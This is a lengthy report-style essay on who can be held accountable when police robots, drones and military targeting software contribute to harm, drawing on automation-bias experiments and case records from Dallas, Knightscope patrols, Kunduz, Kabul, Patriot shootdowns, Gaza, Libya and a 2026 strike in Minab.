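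People also distinguish between blame for the past and duties for the future. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed an AI about as much as a human doing the same task, but assigned more of the continuing and future responsibilities to the human. They also expected both to justify their decisions. That expectation is close to accountability in Bovens's sense, although only a person can face a committee and suffer the consequences of a bad answer.

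None of these experiments tests whether an outsider can find out who gave an order, because participants learn from the vignette who did what. Kneer and Christen asked about a pilot and a general, so participants could not blame an official who had bought the aircraft or an engineer who had set its limits. In the number-plate case, the driver would have to discover that the systems administrator existed before blaming them. Stedtler and Leventi mention research showing that people credit many contributors with a success but hold fewer responsible for a failure. If investigators in a real inquiry do the same, they are likely to blame the people whose names they learn first.

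### Whether supervisors check

Human approval protects the public only if the person who approves would notice a mistake. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the same events among students without it, although both groups could see the instruments.

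The largest experiment in a military setting is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The study examined who would defer to an AI and who would ignore it. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer.

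How much participants relied on the machine depended on how much they already knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also varied with participants' confidence, the difficulty of the task and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

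The experiment doesn't establish that a half-day introduction to AI would leave a force's operators at the worst point on the curve, because Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge and did not assign it at random. People who have picked up a little about AI may simply be enthusiasts. The participants were also members of the public who were not trained to identify aircraft. No direct replication appears to have been published yet, so it is uncertain whether the curve would look the same among radar operators.

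Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission decided whether briefly glimpsed targets were enemies or civilians, then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, but participants reversed their decisions in most of the cases where it disagreed, which made them much less accurate. Their deference is more understandable because the images had left them uncertain, though an operator reading a blurred photograph of a number plate would also be uncertain.

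Screen layout also affects how supervisors see their role. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, software disabled the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available.

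Participants with a single option made better choices than the others in the first nine emergencies, because the software always left the right action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, those with one option felt less responsible than the rest, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they held the developer, so those with one option felt less responsible without holding the developer more responsible.

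Faas and colleagues did not test whether supervisors catch a machine's errors, since the software was right until the last round, when no choice could have helped. Participants rejected every option in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, but doing so could not have saved the drone either. The result is more relevant to the number-plate operator, whose screen in effect offered only a "confirm" button. Such a screen might make him quicker, but he would have some reason to say that the decision was never really his. A second button would help only if he had the time and information to use it. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add "pseudo-choices", which make a supervisor feel responsible without giving him real control.

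Some researchers have recruited participants who more closely resemble the people who would do this work. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, military cadets played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage, with an AI involved in the decision. Cadets have some military training and expect to take orders, but they know that nobody dies in a simulation.

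Experiments can reproduce the participants' background more easily than the rarity of errors in real work. Experimenters usually make the machine fail often, because they need enough failures to analyse. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore make supervisors look more vigilant than they would be after months in a control room.

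Rare errors also make it hard for a force to tell whether its supervisors are checking alerts at all. A supervisor with thirty seconds for each alert handles 960 in an eight-hour shift. If one alert in 200 is wrong, she should see about five wrong alerts per shift. If she pressed "confirm" every time without looking, she would be right 99.5 per cent of the time, so her record would look excellent.

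Airports measure this with X-ray machines that occasionally insert a fake image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag and record whether the screener notices. A police force could similarly add invented plate alerts to an operator's queue, as long as nobody sent officers in response. This would be a controlled experiment with trained staff in their own workplace. If the force repeated it with half as many alerts per operator, it would also learn how many of the missed errors were due to the workload, which someone other than the operator sets.

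## The record of police robots and drones

No police force appears to have published such a test of the people who watch its robots. Outsiders learn about real deployments mostly from news reports, vendors' announcements and documents that journalists had to request. For each deployment, they would want to know who authorised the machine, who set its instructions, who was watching through its cameras, what the force published, and who answered for it when something went wrong.

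### Dallas, July 2016

Dallas police killed Micah Johnson with a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot, not a patrol robot. Carpenter (2023), in *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing*, calls this the only known case of an American police force killing someone with a robot. Johnson, a former Army reservist, had shot dead five officers at a protest march and was holding out in a hallway of a community college.

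By most accounts the order came from the police chief, David Brown. CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) reports that Brown told his tactical team to find a creative way of stopping Johnson without exposing another officer to his fire. Brown then went to update the public, and the team had a plan by the time he came back. "I approved it," he said on television three days after the attack, according to The Washington Times (2016).

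*Standoff* (Thompson, 2020), a book about the attack, describes the decision from the viewpoint of lower-ranking officers. Jeremy Borchardt, an explosives specialist, had considered tear gas, shooting through the walls and bringing down the ceiling. A federal agency had lent the team a robot that could carry explosives, and he had been using it to put small charges on doors. He proposed sending a robot to Johnson with a pound of explosive. His sergeant, Josh Hertel, at first refused, because the team normally used a few grams and he feared that the blast would injure officers or let Johnson escape. Borchardt argued that the department's general orders allowed an officer to use any available weapon when deadly force was justified. Hertel gave in and told the team to start building, though neither man knew whether the commanders would agree.

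These accounts are consistent. Brown asked for a plan, his officers designed one, and he approved it. DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) quotes him as saying he asked how much explosive they were using and told them not to bring the building down, and "that was the extent of my guidance". So Brown authorised the killing, while Borchardt and Hertel chose the weapon and the size of the charge. They relied on a standing order whose author probably did not have a robot in mind. In Carpenter's later, simpler version, Brown directs his squad to fetch the robot, attach the explosive and detonate it. That version makes the responsible official easy to identify but leaves out the sergeant, who nearly stopped the plan.

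In 2021, the Dallas television station WFAA reconstructed the last few minutes before the explosion. Borchardt drove the robot down the hallway, with a library book holding the explosive steady. Johnson had heard that the robot was bringing him a phone. Borchardt pressed the detonator twice and nothing happened. As he pressed it a third time, a colleague pressed a backup detonator, which set off the charge and killed Johnson. The station names Borchardt but not the colleague, so readers know who thought of the bomb, who approved it and who drove the robot, but not who set off the charge.

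Brown spoke openly about his own role, but the department was less open with its files. Within two weeks journalists had made at least 17 requests for records, and according to Courthouse News the department wanted to withhold "highly intimate or embarrassing" information that it considered of no legitimate concern to the public. *Dallas Police Records on Robot Bomb* (Silverman, 2016) contains the correspondence over one request, in which the journalist Jacob Silverman asked for any video that the robot had recorded. He paid $3.55 and received scanned incident reports but no video, while the department insisted that it had mailed him the records.

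A grand jury declined to charge the officers in January 2018. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reports that prosecutors then returned all the evidence to the police. A grand jury is a forum in Bovens's sense, since it can question witnesses and its decision can lead to a trial. But it meets in secret, so the public learned only that the jurors would not support a prosecution, not whether they had looked at the general orders or the size of the explosive charge. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*, based partly on Associated Press material, noted that little more was known about the decision to use the robot. Brown had written about the decision in his autobiography, but he said he had deliberately not looked at the investigative file.

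WFAA asked for the whole file in October 2018. The city resisted, and even after the Texas attorney general ruled for the station, the department released very little for more than a year. Most of the material came out only in the six months before the fifth anniversary, after the station complained to the attorney general again. Although the department withheld records for years, nobody has shown that it disguised the chain of command.

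Before anyone was hurt, San Francisco had to decide whether its police could use robots to kill, because a state law required them to request a policy on military equipment. In late 2022 the city's supervisors voted to allow this as a last resort, but they withdrew their support after a week of protest.

### Patrol robots

Patrol robots have seldom hurt anyone, as far as the public record shows, and many have not lasted long. Proof News, a non-profit news outlet, found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended, according to *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, which it published with 404 Media. Most of the contracts and cancellations involved Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company whose tall white robots patrol car parks and shopping centres.

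The reporters often could not find out why a deployment had ended. New York's leaders did not answer questions about a robot that Mayor Eric Adams had put in the Times Square subway station, and Knightscope's chief executive declined to discuss the cancelled programmes. San Antonio's airport did explain why it turned down a one-year lease for $21,000. Its spokesperson said that in a one-month trial the robot had trouble scanning badges and finding its way around, and responded poorly to door alarms. What the public learned depended on whether somebody chose to reply, which Bovens would not call accountability.

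Manufacturers have done most of the explaining after robot accidents. In 2016 a Knightscope robot ran over the foot of a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre. The company apologised for a "freakish accident" and said the robot had swerved to avoid the child, who ran backwards into it. That account may be accurate, but the company was judging its own product. An independent investigator would have wanted the sensor data and the name of whoever decided how close the robot could come to a person.

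People may also misunderstand who is on the other end of a robot. In 2019 a fight broke out in a park in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, and Cogo Guebara pressed the emergency button on the police department's Knightscope robot. The robot played a message telling her to step out of the way. The police chief told NBC News that the button did not yet connect to his department and that calls went to Knightscope instead.

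That robot's surveillance functions were more extensive. According to *What the Watchbot Sees*, it compares its images with police databases of persons of interest and alerts the police to a match. It also picks up signals from nearby wireless devices. Ankney's *Police Robo Stalkers in a Location Near You* reports that the police told the mayor in a proposal that the robot could identify smartphones within 500 feet. The system keeps its data for two weeks, during which the police can download whatever they want. If officers stopped someone because of a false match, that person would have two weeks to find out that a robot was involved and ask for the recording. After that, only what the police had saved would remain.

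WOSU (2026), a public broadcaster, reports that Dublin, Ohio, began using a Knightscope robot called DubBot on 25 July 2025 and ended the pilot on 12 May 2026. The city had paid $128,080 for a year's use of two robots, but it never deployed the second and expected to get $60,532 back. DubBot identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and contributed to no arrests. A city spokeswoman said that it "did not fully meet our operational needs". News reports disagree about where it patrolled. 404 Media places it in a downtown park, but Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen* and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… cop out* place it in a parking garage. The park was probably the one the city had intended for the second robot.

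Ten months without an incident supports few conclusions. The garage may have been quiet, the robot may have deterred thieves, or it may have failed to notice them. Salem, Oregon, had a similar problem after a three-month trial of robots in a downtown parking garage. Complaints about the garage fell sharply, but a police sergeant could not say whether the robots had a lasting effect or new traffic-calming devices caused the drop. An uneventful pilot also does not show how a city would handle a complaint, because nobody had to answer for a false alert.

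The person behind a robot is especially well hidden when he speaks through it. A security company called Undaunted runs robot dogs at apartment complexes, building sites and car parks around Atlanta. IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta* describes footage in which a voice from one of them orders two suspected car thieves to move away, and they run. The company's founder says that there is a person speaking behind every robot, but the two men could not have known who was speaking, where he was or whether he had any authority over them. The company is reportedly seeking contracts with police forces. If it gets them, a voice from a robot might belong to an officer, a private guard or a contractor in another state, and the people hearing it would be unable to tell which.

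Knightscope now advertises a supervisor who will be "the accountable human in the loop" and "the named individual on the receipt". This is marketing, but it suggests that naming someone is commercially practical. However, the named person would be one of Knightscope's own supervisors and may have had no say in the customer's decision to watch a particular street. Anyone who wanted to complain would also need a right to see the receipt.

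### Driverless patrol cars

The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office unveiled its donated autonomous patrol car in October 2025. According to Police1, the car cannot pull drivers over or issue tickets. *Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office Unveils Nation's 1st Autonomous Cruiser* (Cetoute, 2025) reports that a deputy will ride in it for at least the first year. If something goes wrong during that year, a witness will be able to identify an officer. But the deputy could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a fault in a route or an alert rule that someone else set.

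The sheriff, Rosie Cordero-Stutz, has publicly taken responsibility for the project. The donor's influence is harder to judge. *Miami-Dade Sheriff’s Office Launches Nation’s First Autonomous Patrol Vehicle* (Ballou, 2025), an article on the county's website, says that the non-profit Policing Lab paid for the car's development and deployment. This gives the lab an obvious interest in a favourable evaluation.

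The evaluation was supposed to cover response times, deterrence, officer safety and public trust over twelve months. But according to a press release on Business Wire, the car would spend the pilot with the Community Affairs Bureau, appearing at public events where the sheriff's team would ask residents what they thought of it. Their answers could provide some evidence about trust, at least among people who attend such events, but could hardly show whether the car shortens response times. To measure deterrence, the sheriff's office would have to send the car to some areas regularly and compare them with similar areas it did not visit.

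In January 2026 WLRN still described the car as getting ready for service. In *When the patrol car drives itself*, a favourable article, police captain Cardona claims that the car has demonstrated the potential benefits of such vehicles, but she gives no measurements. The twelve months ended in about October 2026, and the sheriff's office does not appear to have published any results.

*Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* reports that Raleigh's police chief, Rico Boyce, was proposing driverless patrol cars for his city at about that time. Miami-Dade's pilot gives him little evidence to cite. Raleigh was only considering the idea, so its council could still ask who would choose the downtown routes, who could change them and who would watch the video, and refuse the cars if nobody could say.

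### Drones sent to emergency calls

Police drones have spread much faster than ground robots. In a "drone as first responder" programme, police launch a drone from a rooftop dock when someone calls for help, and it often reaches the scene before any officer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally requires a pilot to keep the aircraft in sight, so a force that wants to fly a drone across a city from a desk needs a waiver.

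The FAA issued 976 waivers for drone-as-first-responder programmes between 2018 and April 2025, according to *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (2026), a post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The FAA then simplified the procedure, and by February 2026 it had issued more than in the previous seven years combined. Some of the agencies that hold waivers are fire departments, and some have not started a programme.

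Police forces usually justify drones by citing serious emergencies, such as a crash or an armed suspect. Police in Chula Vista publish their drone flights, and EFF cites an analysis that found many went to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. A dispatcher who sends a drone to a noisy party is ordering it to film the party, and it may also film everyone it passes on the way. Few cities publish enough data for anyone to repeat the analysis.

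Until recently each pilot could fly only one drone at a time. The police in Las Vegas gained approval in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee several, and the New York Power Authority followed in January 2026. In March the manufacturer Skydio announced that 12 more public safety agencies, including the police in New York, San Francisco, Omaha and Redmond, had approval for up to four drones per pilot. DroneXL, an enthusiastic trade site, points out that the announcement omitted the conditions of each waiver.

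The pilot sees all four drones on one map, with live video from each. Software plans the flight paths around buildings and restricted airspace. The pilot can take manual control of any one drone with a click, or order them all to pause, descend or return. For most of a flight, then, the pilot supervises the software and can override it. This appeals to police forces because they need fewer pilots. Las Vegas police made more than 10,000 drone flights in 2025, an average of about 27 a day.

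According to DroneXL, the FAA's main concern was whether one pilot could supervise several aircraft safely. A pilot who can do that may still be unable to pay attention to four scenes on the ground. Suppose she is watching a suspected burglar through one camera while another drone hovers above a family's garden for ten minutes. Her login would identify her immediately, which is more than the driver in the number-plate case could learn about the operator. But she might truthfully say that she had not been looking. The family's complaint would then concern whoever gave her four drones, or whoever chose where idle drones wait. Many drones broadcast an identifier in flight, but it does not name either of those people.

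### Robot dogs and the immigration agency

Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025) reports that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use Spot, a four-legged robot. The figure came from the manufacturer, Boston Dynamics. Spot can walk some routes by itself, but in police work an operator generally steers it with a tablet while watching its video. A longer extract from the article, reproduced by HuffPost Greece, names one operator, the Massachusetts trooper John Ragosa. He used Spot to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage and fired at officers, and the police then used tear gas and arrested him. In that case the public can tell which force used the robot, who operated it and why.

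US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plans to spend $1 million to $2 million on Spot robots and equipment. HuffPost Greece, citing a government funding document, reports the agency wants to use the robots to inspect dangerous or confined places before its officers enter. At the quoted price of about $75,000 each, the money would buy 13 to 26 robots. The Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of theirs with accessories, and at that price ICE could buy four to eight.

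Checking a building for an armed man is a sensible use of a robot. Each of these robots would have a remote operator, but people outside the agency might not be able to identify that person. Masked immigration agents are already hard to identify, and a family that saw only a robot come through the door would know even less about who was operating it. The purchase plan shows who is buying the robots and roughly why, but not who may send one into a home or how long the agency will keep the video.

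### Deployments outside the United States

Reports from other countries tend to focus on what the machines can do. In China, a robot called AnBot began patrolling Shenzhen's airport in 2016 with cameras and an electric prod that a remote operator could trigger. English-language coverage dealt much more with the prod than with who was allowed to use it. The News International's *AI-powered police robots to fight crime by 2028* mentions humanoid robots that direct traffic at China's borders, but not which force runs them. The city of Athens introduced its municipal police's robot dog in a social media video, with a caption saying the dog doesn't eat or get tired.

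Singapore disclosed more about its September 2021 trial of Xavier patrol robots, which spent three weeks in a busy part of the Toa Payoh district. The robots looked for smoking in prohibited areas, illegal street trading, badly parked bicycles and gatherings that broke the pandemic rules, and sent alerts to a control room. The government announced this list in advance and named the public agencies involved, so a resident who objected to the surveillance would at least have known what the robots were looking for and where to complain.

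### Evidence that robots can make police easier to trace

Much of this record is reassuring. Most of the machines only observe, and a human officer decides whether to use force. Apart from Dallas, Carpenter found no widely reported case of American police using a robot to kill or maim anyone, although police in Maine twice used robots to blow up property during a standoff. In Dallas, the most senior person in the chain of command identified himself within days.

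A robot can also leave better evidence than a patrol officer's notebook, because it may store video, its position and each command it received. In Dallas, the robot's camera showed Borchardt that Johnson was crouching with his rifle raised, then almost lying down, as the robot approached. If the system kept that video, investigators could check Borchardt's account of Johnson's last moments, which they could not have done if Borchardt had fired a rifle through a wall.

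Yet WFAA's reconstruction relied mainly on interviews and on officers' body and car cameras. A robot should therefore be compared with a patrol that has body cameras, which makes the robot's advantage smaller. A recording is also useful only to people who can obtain it. Obtaining it took years in Dallas, and in Huntington Park the data would normally have been lost in two weeks.

Observation can also lead to force. Denise Green ended up on her knees in handcuffs because a plate reader made a mistake. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor quoted by 404 Media, regards security robots as mostly theatre, while Brian Hofer, a privacy campaigner, sees them as part of a system of mass surveillance. Both could be right, since a robot may catch no thieves and still record the number plate of every car in the garage, as Salem's robots did before sharing their data with the police.

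### Gaps in the record

| Deployment | Who authorised it | Who set its instructions | Who was watching | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas bomb robot | Chief Brown | Borchardt and Hertel, with one limit from the chief | Borchardt | Brown, to the press; the officers' conduct went to a secret grand jury |
| Dublin's DubBot | The city | Unclear | Unclear | A spokeswoman, when the pilot ended |
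| Miami-Dade patrol car | Sheriff Cordero-Stutz | Unclear | A deputy in the car | No known incident |
| Undaunted's robot dogs | Property managers | Unclear | An unnamed remote operator | The company's founder, to the press |
| Four drones to one pilot | The FAA and each agency | A dispatcher or pilot, with software choosing the path | One pilot | No known incident |

Whoever authorised a machine is usually identifiable, because someone signed a contract or held a press conference. The third column is the emptiest because, outside Dallas, the public record seldom shows who chose a route, a watch list or a threshold.

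Nobody appears to keep a complete count of the machines. Carpenter reports that no federal agency tracks the use of robots to kill or injure suspects. Proof News relied on news articles and contract holders willing to talk, so it will have missed robots that attracted no attention. Police may also revive a programme they have ended. 404 Media recounts that New York's police returned a leased Spot in 2021 after a public outcry, but Bloomberg says they later reinstated the programme and bought two. None of these counts covers false alerts, complaints, or cases in which somebody asked for an operator's name and did not get it.

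The missing information biases the record in two ways. The machines probably look less reliable than they are, because journalists are more likely to write about a robot that falls into a fountain than about one that circles a warehouse for three years without trouble. The chains of command behind the machines probably look easier to trace than they are, because a case becomes public only if someone notices the harm, connects it with a machine and finds a person to ask. If police stop a driver because of a robot's false alert, the driver may never learn that a robot was involved and so have no reason to complain about it.

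The Dallas case is well documented because the attack was national news, the chief wanted to defend his decision, and a television station spent almost three years trying to get the files. A wrongful stop in a parking garage would attract none of that attention.

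## The record of military strikes and their investigations

Armies have investigated many more deaths than the police forces that use robots, so their records allow a rough test of whether automation itself hides who made a decision. If it does, the chain of command should be harder to trace for automated strikes than for strikes in which people made every decision. The comparison has to start with ordinary strikes, because armies withheld names long before they had software that recommended targets.

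### Kunduz and Kabul

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired 211 shells at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). At least 42 people died. Afghan troops wanted to retake an intelligence service building that the Taliban had seized, and they supplied its coordinates. An American controller on the ground, who could see neither building, passed the coordinates to the aircraft. The crew had just moved further away to avoid a missile, which made the aiming system less accurate, and the system pointed them to an empty field. They looked for a nearby building that fitted the description and settled on the hospital. The American special forces commander on the ground authorised the attack.

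Several people could have prevented the strike on the MSF hospital. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to the American military days earlier, but the aircraft's crew had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the target's coordinates to a headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had the list but did not notice that the target was on it.

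The American commander in Afghanistan, General John Campbell, first said that Afghan forces had asked for the strike, then told the Senate that the decision had been American. In April 2016 US Central Command, which oversaw American operations in Afghanistan, published a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages. The military had disciplined 16 people, including a general, with penalties such as reprimands and removal from command, but withheld their names. It brought no criminal charges because the investigators concluded that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. MSF wanted an independent international inquiry, but neither the American nor the Afghan government gave the required consent.

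On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, a team of analysts and drone operators followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours. They mistook its driver for a terrorist and his water containers for explosives. Their drone strike killed the driver, an aid worker called Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other people, seven of them children.

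General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul a "righteous strike". The New York Times then published an investigation that contradicted him. A week later the head of Central Command, General Kenneth McKenzie, admitted the mistake and said he was fully responsible, but he did not name the officer who had authorised the launch. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law. His full report stayed classified, and in December the Pentagon said it would punish nobody. The New York Times had to sue to obtain part of an earlier investigation, which it received in redacted form more than a year after the strike.

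In both cases the investigators seem to have had no difficulty finding out who did what. The public learned the ranks and roles of some people in the chain but almost none of their names. McKenzie answered for everyone below him, one of Bovens's four ways of coping with the problem of many hands, but he faced no formal consequence.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies objects on radar by their speed, height and course. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, and on 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him, but nobody was hurt.

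In May 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, including many that Iraq did not possess. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery had no link to the wider air-defence network because its communications equipment had not yet arrived. Its crew, who had trained to recognise threats rather than false alarms, had about a minute to decide and fired on the aircraft.

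That crew chose to fire, but the order that led to White's death may not have been an order to fire, according to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official. The operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and their superior told them to bring the launchers to readiness. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired when the launchers became ready. On this account, investigators could know who gave the order and its exact words, and still have to ask whether it was an order to attack.

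A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures had been largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It suggested giving the operators more control. The panel also pointed out that the system rarely met the missiles it was built to stop. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,500 friendly flights per missile. With so many friendly flights, even a system with a tiny error rate could be expected to fire on one eventually.

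The published findings explain the machine's error better than the Kunduz report explained Central Command's staff work. But the British summary does not identify who wrote the missile criteria or who decided that a battery without communications was fit for duty. There seems to be no public record of anyone in that chain being punished.

### Target recommendations in Gaza

Israel's army has used software to recommend buildings and people as targets in Gaza. One system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings, and another, Lavender, rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an article that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a recommendation before approving it, mainly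 to check that the target was a man. According to the article, the system had at one point listed 37,000 people, and the army knew that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong.

The Israeli army denies much of this. According to The Cove, a professional site run by the Australian Army, the Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that Lavender helps human analysts and does not replace them, and it called the figures baseless.

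If the figures are right, one officer working alone could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, and the list would have included about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. The figures may be wrong, and the army has published nothing that would let anyone check them. The Cove argues that this uncertainty matters less than it seems to, because either the army had no adequate procedure for approving recommendations at that speed, or it had one but documented it too poorly to withstand independent review. A third possibility is that the army has good records and keeps them secret.

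The same army can identify its decision-makers quickly when it wants to. On 1 April 2024, two days before Abraham's article appeared, Israeli drones killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen. Six of them were foreigners, and their governments demanded answers. Within four days the army had dismissed a colonel and a major, reprimanded three senior commanders and published a summary of what they had done wrong. No comparable inquiry into a death that followed from a Lavender recommendation appears to have been published, so people outside the army do not know whether it would be harder to trace such a death to those responsible.

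### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive and crashes into its target. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* calls it the first weapons system that the United Nations identified as operating autonomously. The claim comes from a few sentences in a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya. The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down" the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating forces a year earlier. It gave the Kargu-2 as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon and said such weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator.

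The panel's evidence is much weaker than the resulting headlines suggested, some of which announced the first killing by an autonomous robot. The panel described what the weapons could do, but did not say that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself on any particular day or that one had killed anybody. It also did not explain how it knew which mode the drones were in, and a wrecked drone may not show that. The chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button, although the company's own advertising had mentioned autonomous operation.

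Nobody has publicly identified the operators, their commander or whoever programmed the drones. A simpler explanation than the drones' autonomy is that foreign governments were breaking an arms embargo during a civil war and had strong reason not to say who was flying which aircraft. The panel would have been left with the same questions about an ordinary remotely piloted drone.

### The school in Minab

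On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of how it happened is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times that relies on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

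The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 the school had its own walls and entrances, and by 2018 satellite pictures showed a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times, says Central Command produced the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

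Staff then entered the site into Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders choose and assign targets. The school was among the targets recommended for the first day. Drawing up such lists had taken staff hours in earlier wars, but the officials said much of the work took minutes with Maven.

The officials said some people at Central Command relied too much on the software and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to one person familiar with the matter, the company added a function after the strike to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

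In this account, people made the decision, not a machine. The White House had demanded an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had closed most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, which the Biden administration had built up after the Kabul strike. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that person did not review the school. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken one person about 167 hours, or four working weeks.

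UN investigators describe the intelligence differently. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, in their view, the United States relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it. An old database entry and a new report about a commander could both have contributed to the attack, but they would lead an investigator to different people, since somebody must have supplied and accepted the new report shortly beforehand. The mission concluded that American forces had acted recklessly and committed a war crime.

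The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility. According to the Los Angeles Times, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that an American missile had hit the school. But President Trump suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he said, "I don't think anybody's going to ever be able to say what happened there." A senior official would not say when the White House learned of the mistake, so it is unclear what Trump knew when he first spoke.

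Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the main investigation in March. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report back until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. By early December, neither document appeared to have been published, and no discipline had been announced.

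Iran has begun legal action over the Minab school strike and submitted evidence in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik of a report from an Iranian state broadcaster. The United States can claim immunity in the European courts, so those cases may fail before a judge considers who approved the target.

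### The cases side by side

| Case | What the machine did | Who gave the order | Who supplied the information | What officials published | Known punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | Aimed the guns; people chose the building | Special forces commander on the ground | Afghan troops, through an American controller | Redacted report, without names | 16 people, unnamed |
| Kabul, 2021 | Carried the camera and missile | An unnamed officer; McKenzie took responsibility | Analysts watching drone video | Summary of findings; part of an earlier inquiry after a lawsuit | None |
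| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Classified the aircraft as a missile | The battery's crew | The radar and its classification criteria | British summary, without names | None known |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Misread radar signals and, by Scharre's account, fired automatically | An officer who ordered the launchers to readiness | The radar | Some findings | None known |
| Lavender, Gaza | Rated people as possible targets | Unnamed officers | Surveillance data | General denials and descriptions | None known |
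| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing by the forces involved | None known |
| Minab, 2026 | Helped to compile and recommend targets | Unnamed officers at Central Command | Defense Intelligence Agency, by press accounts | No findings by early December | None known |

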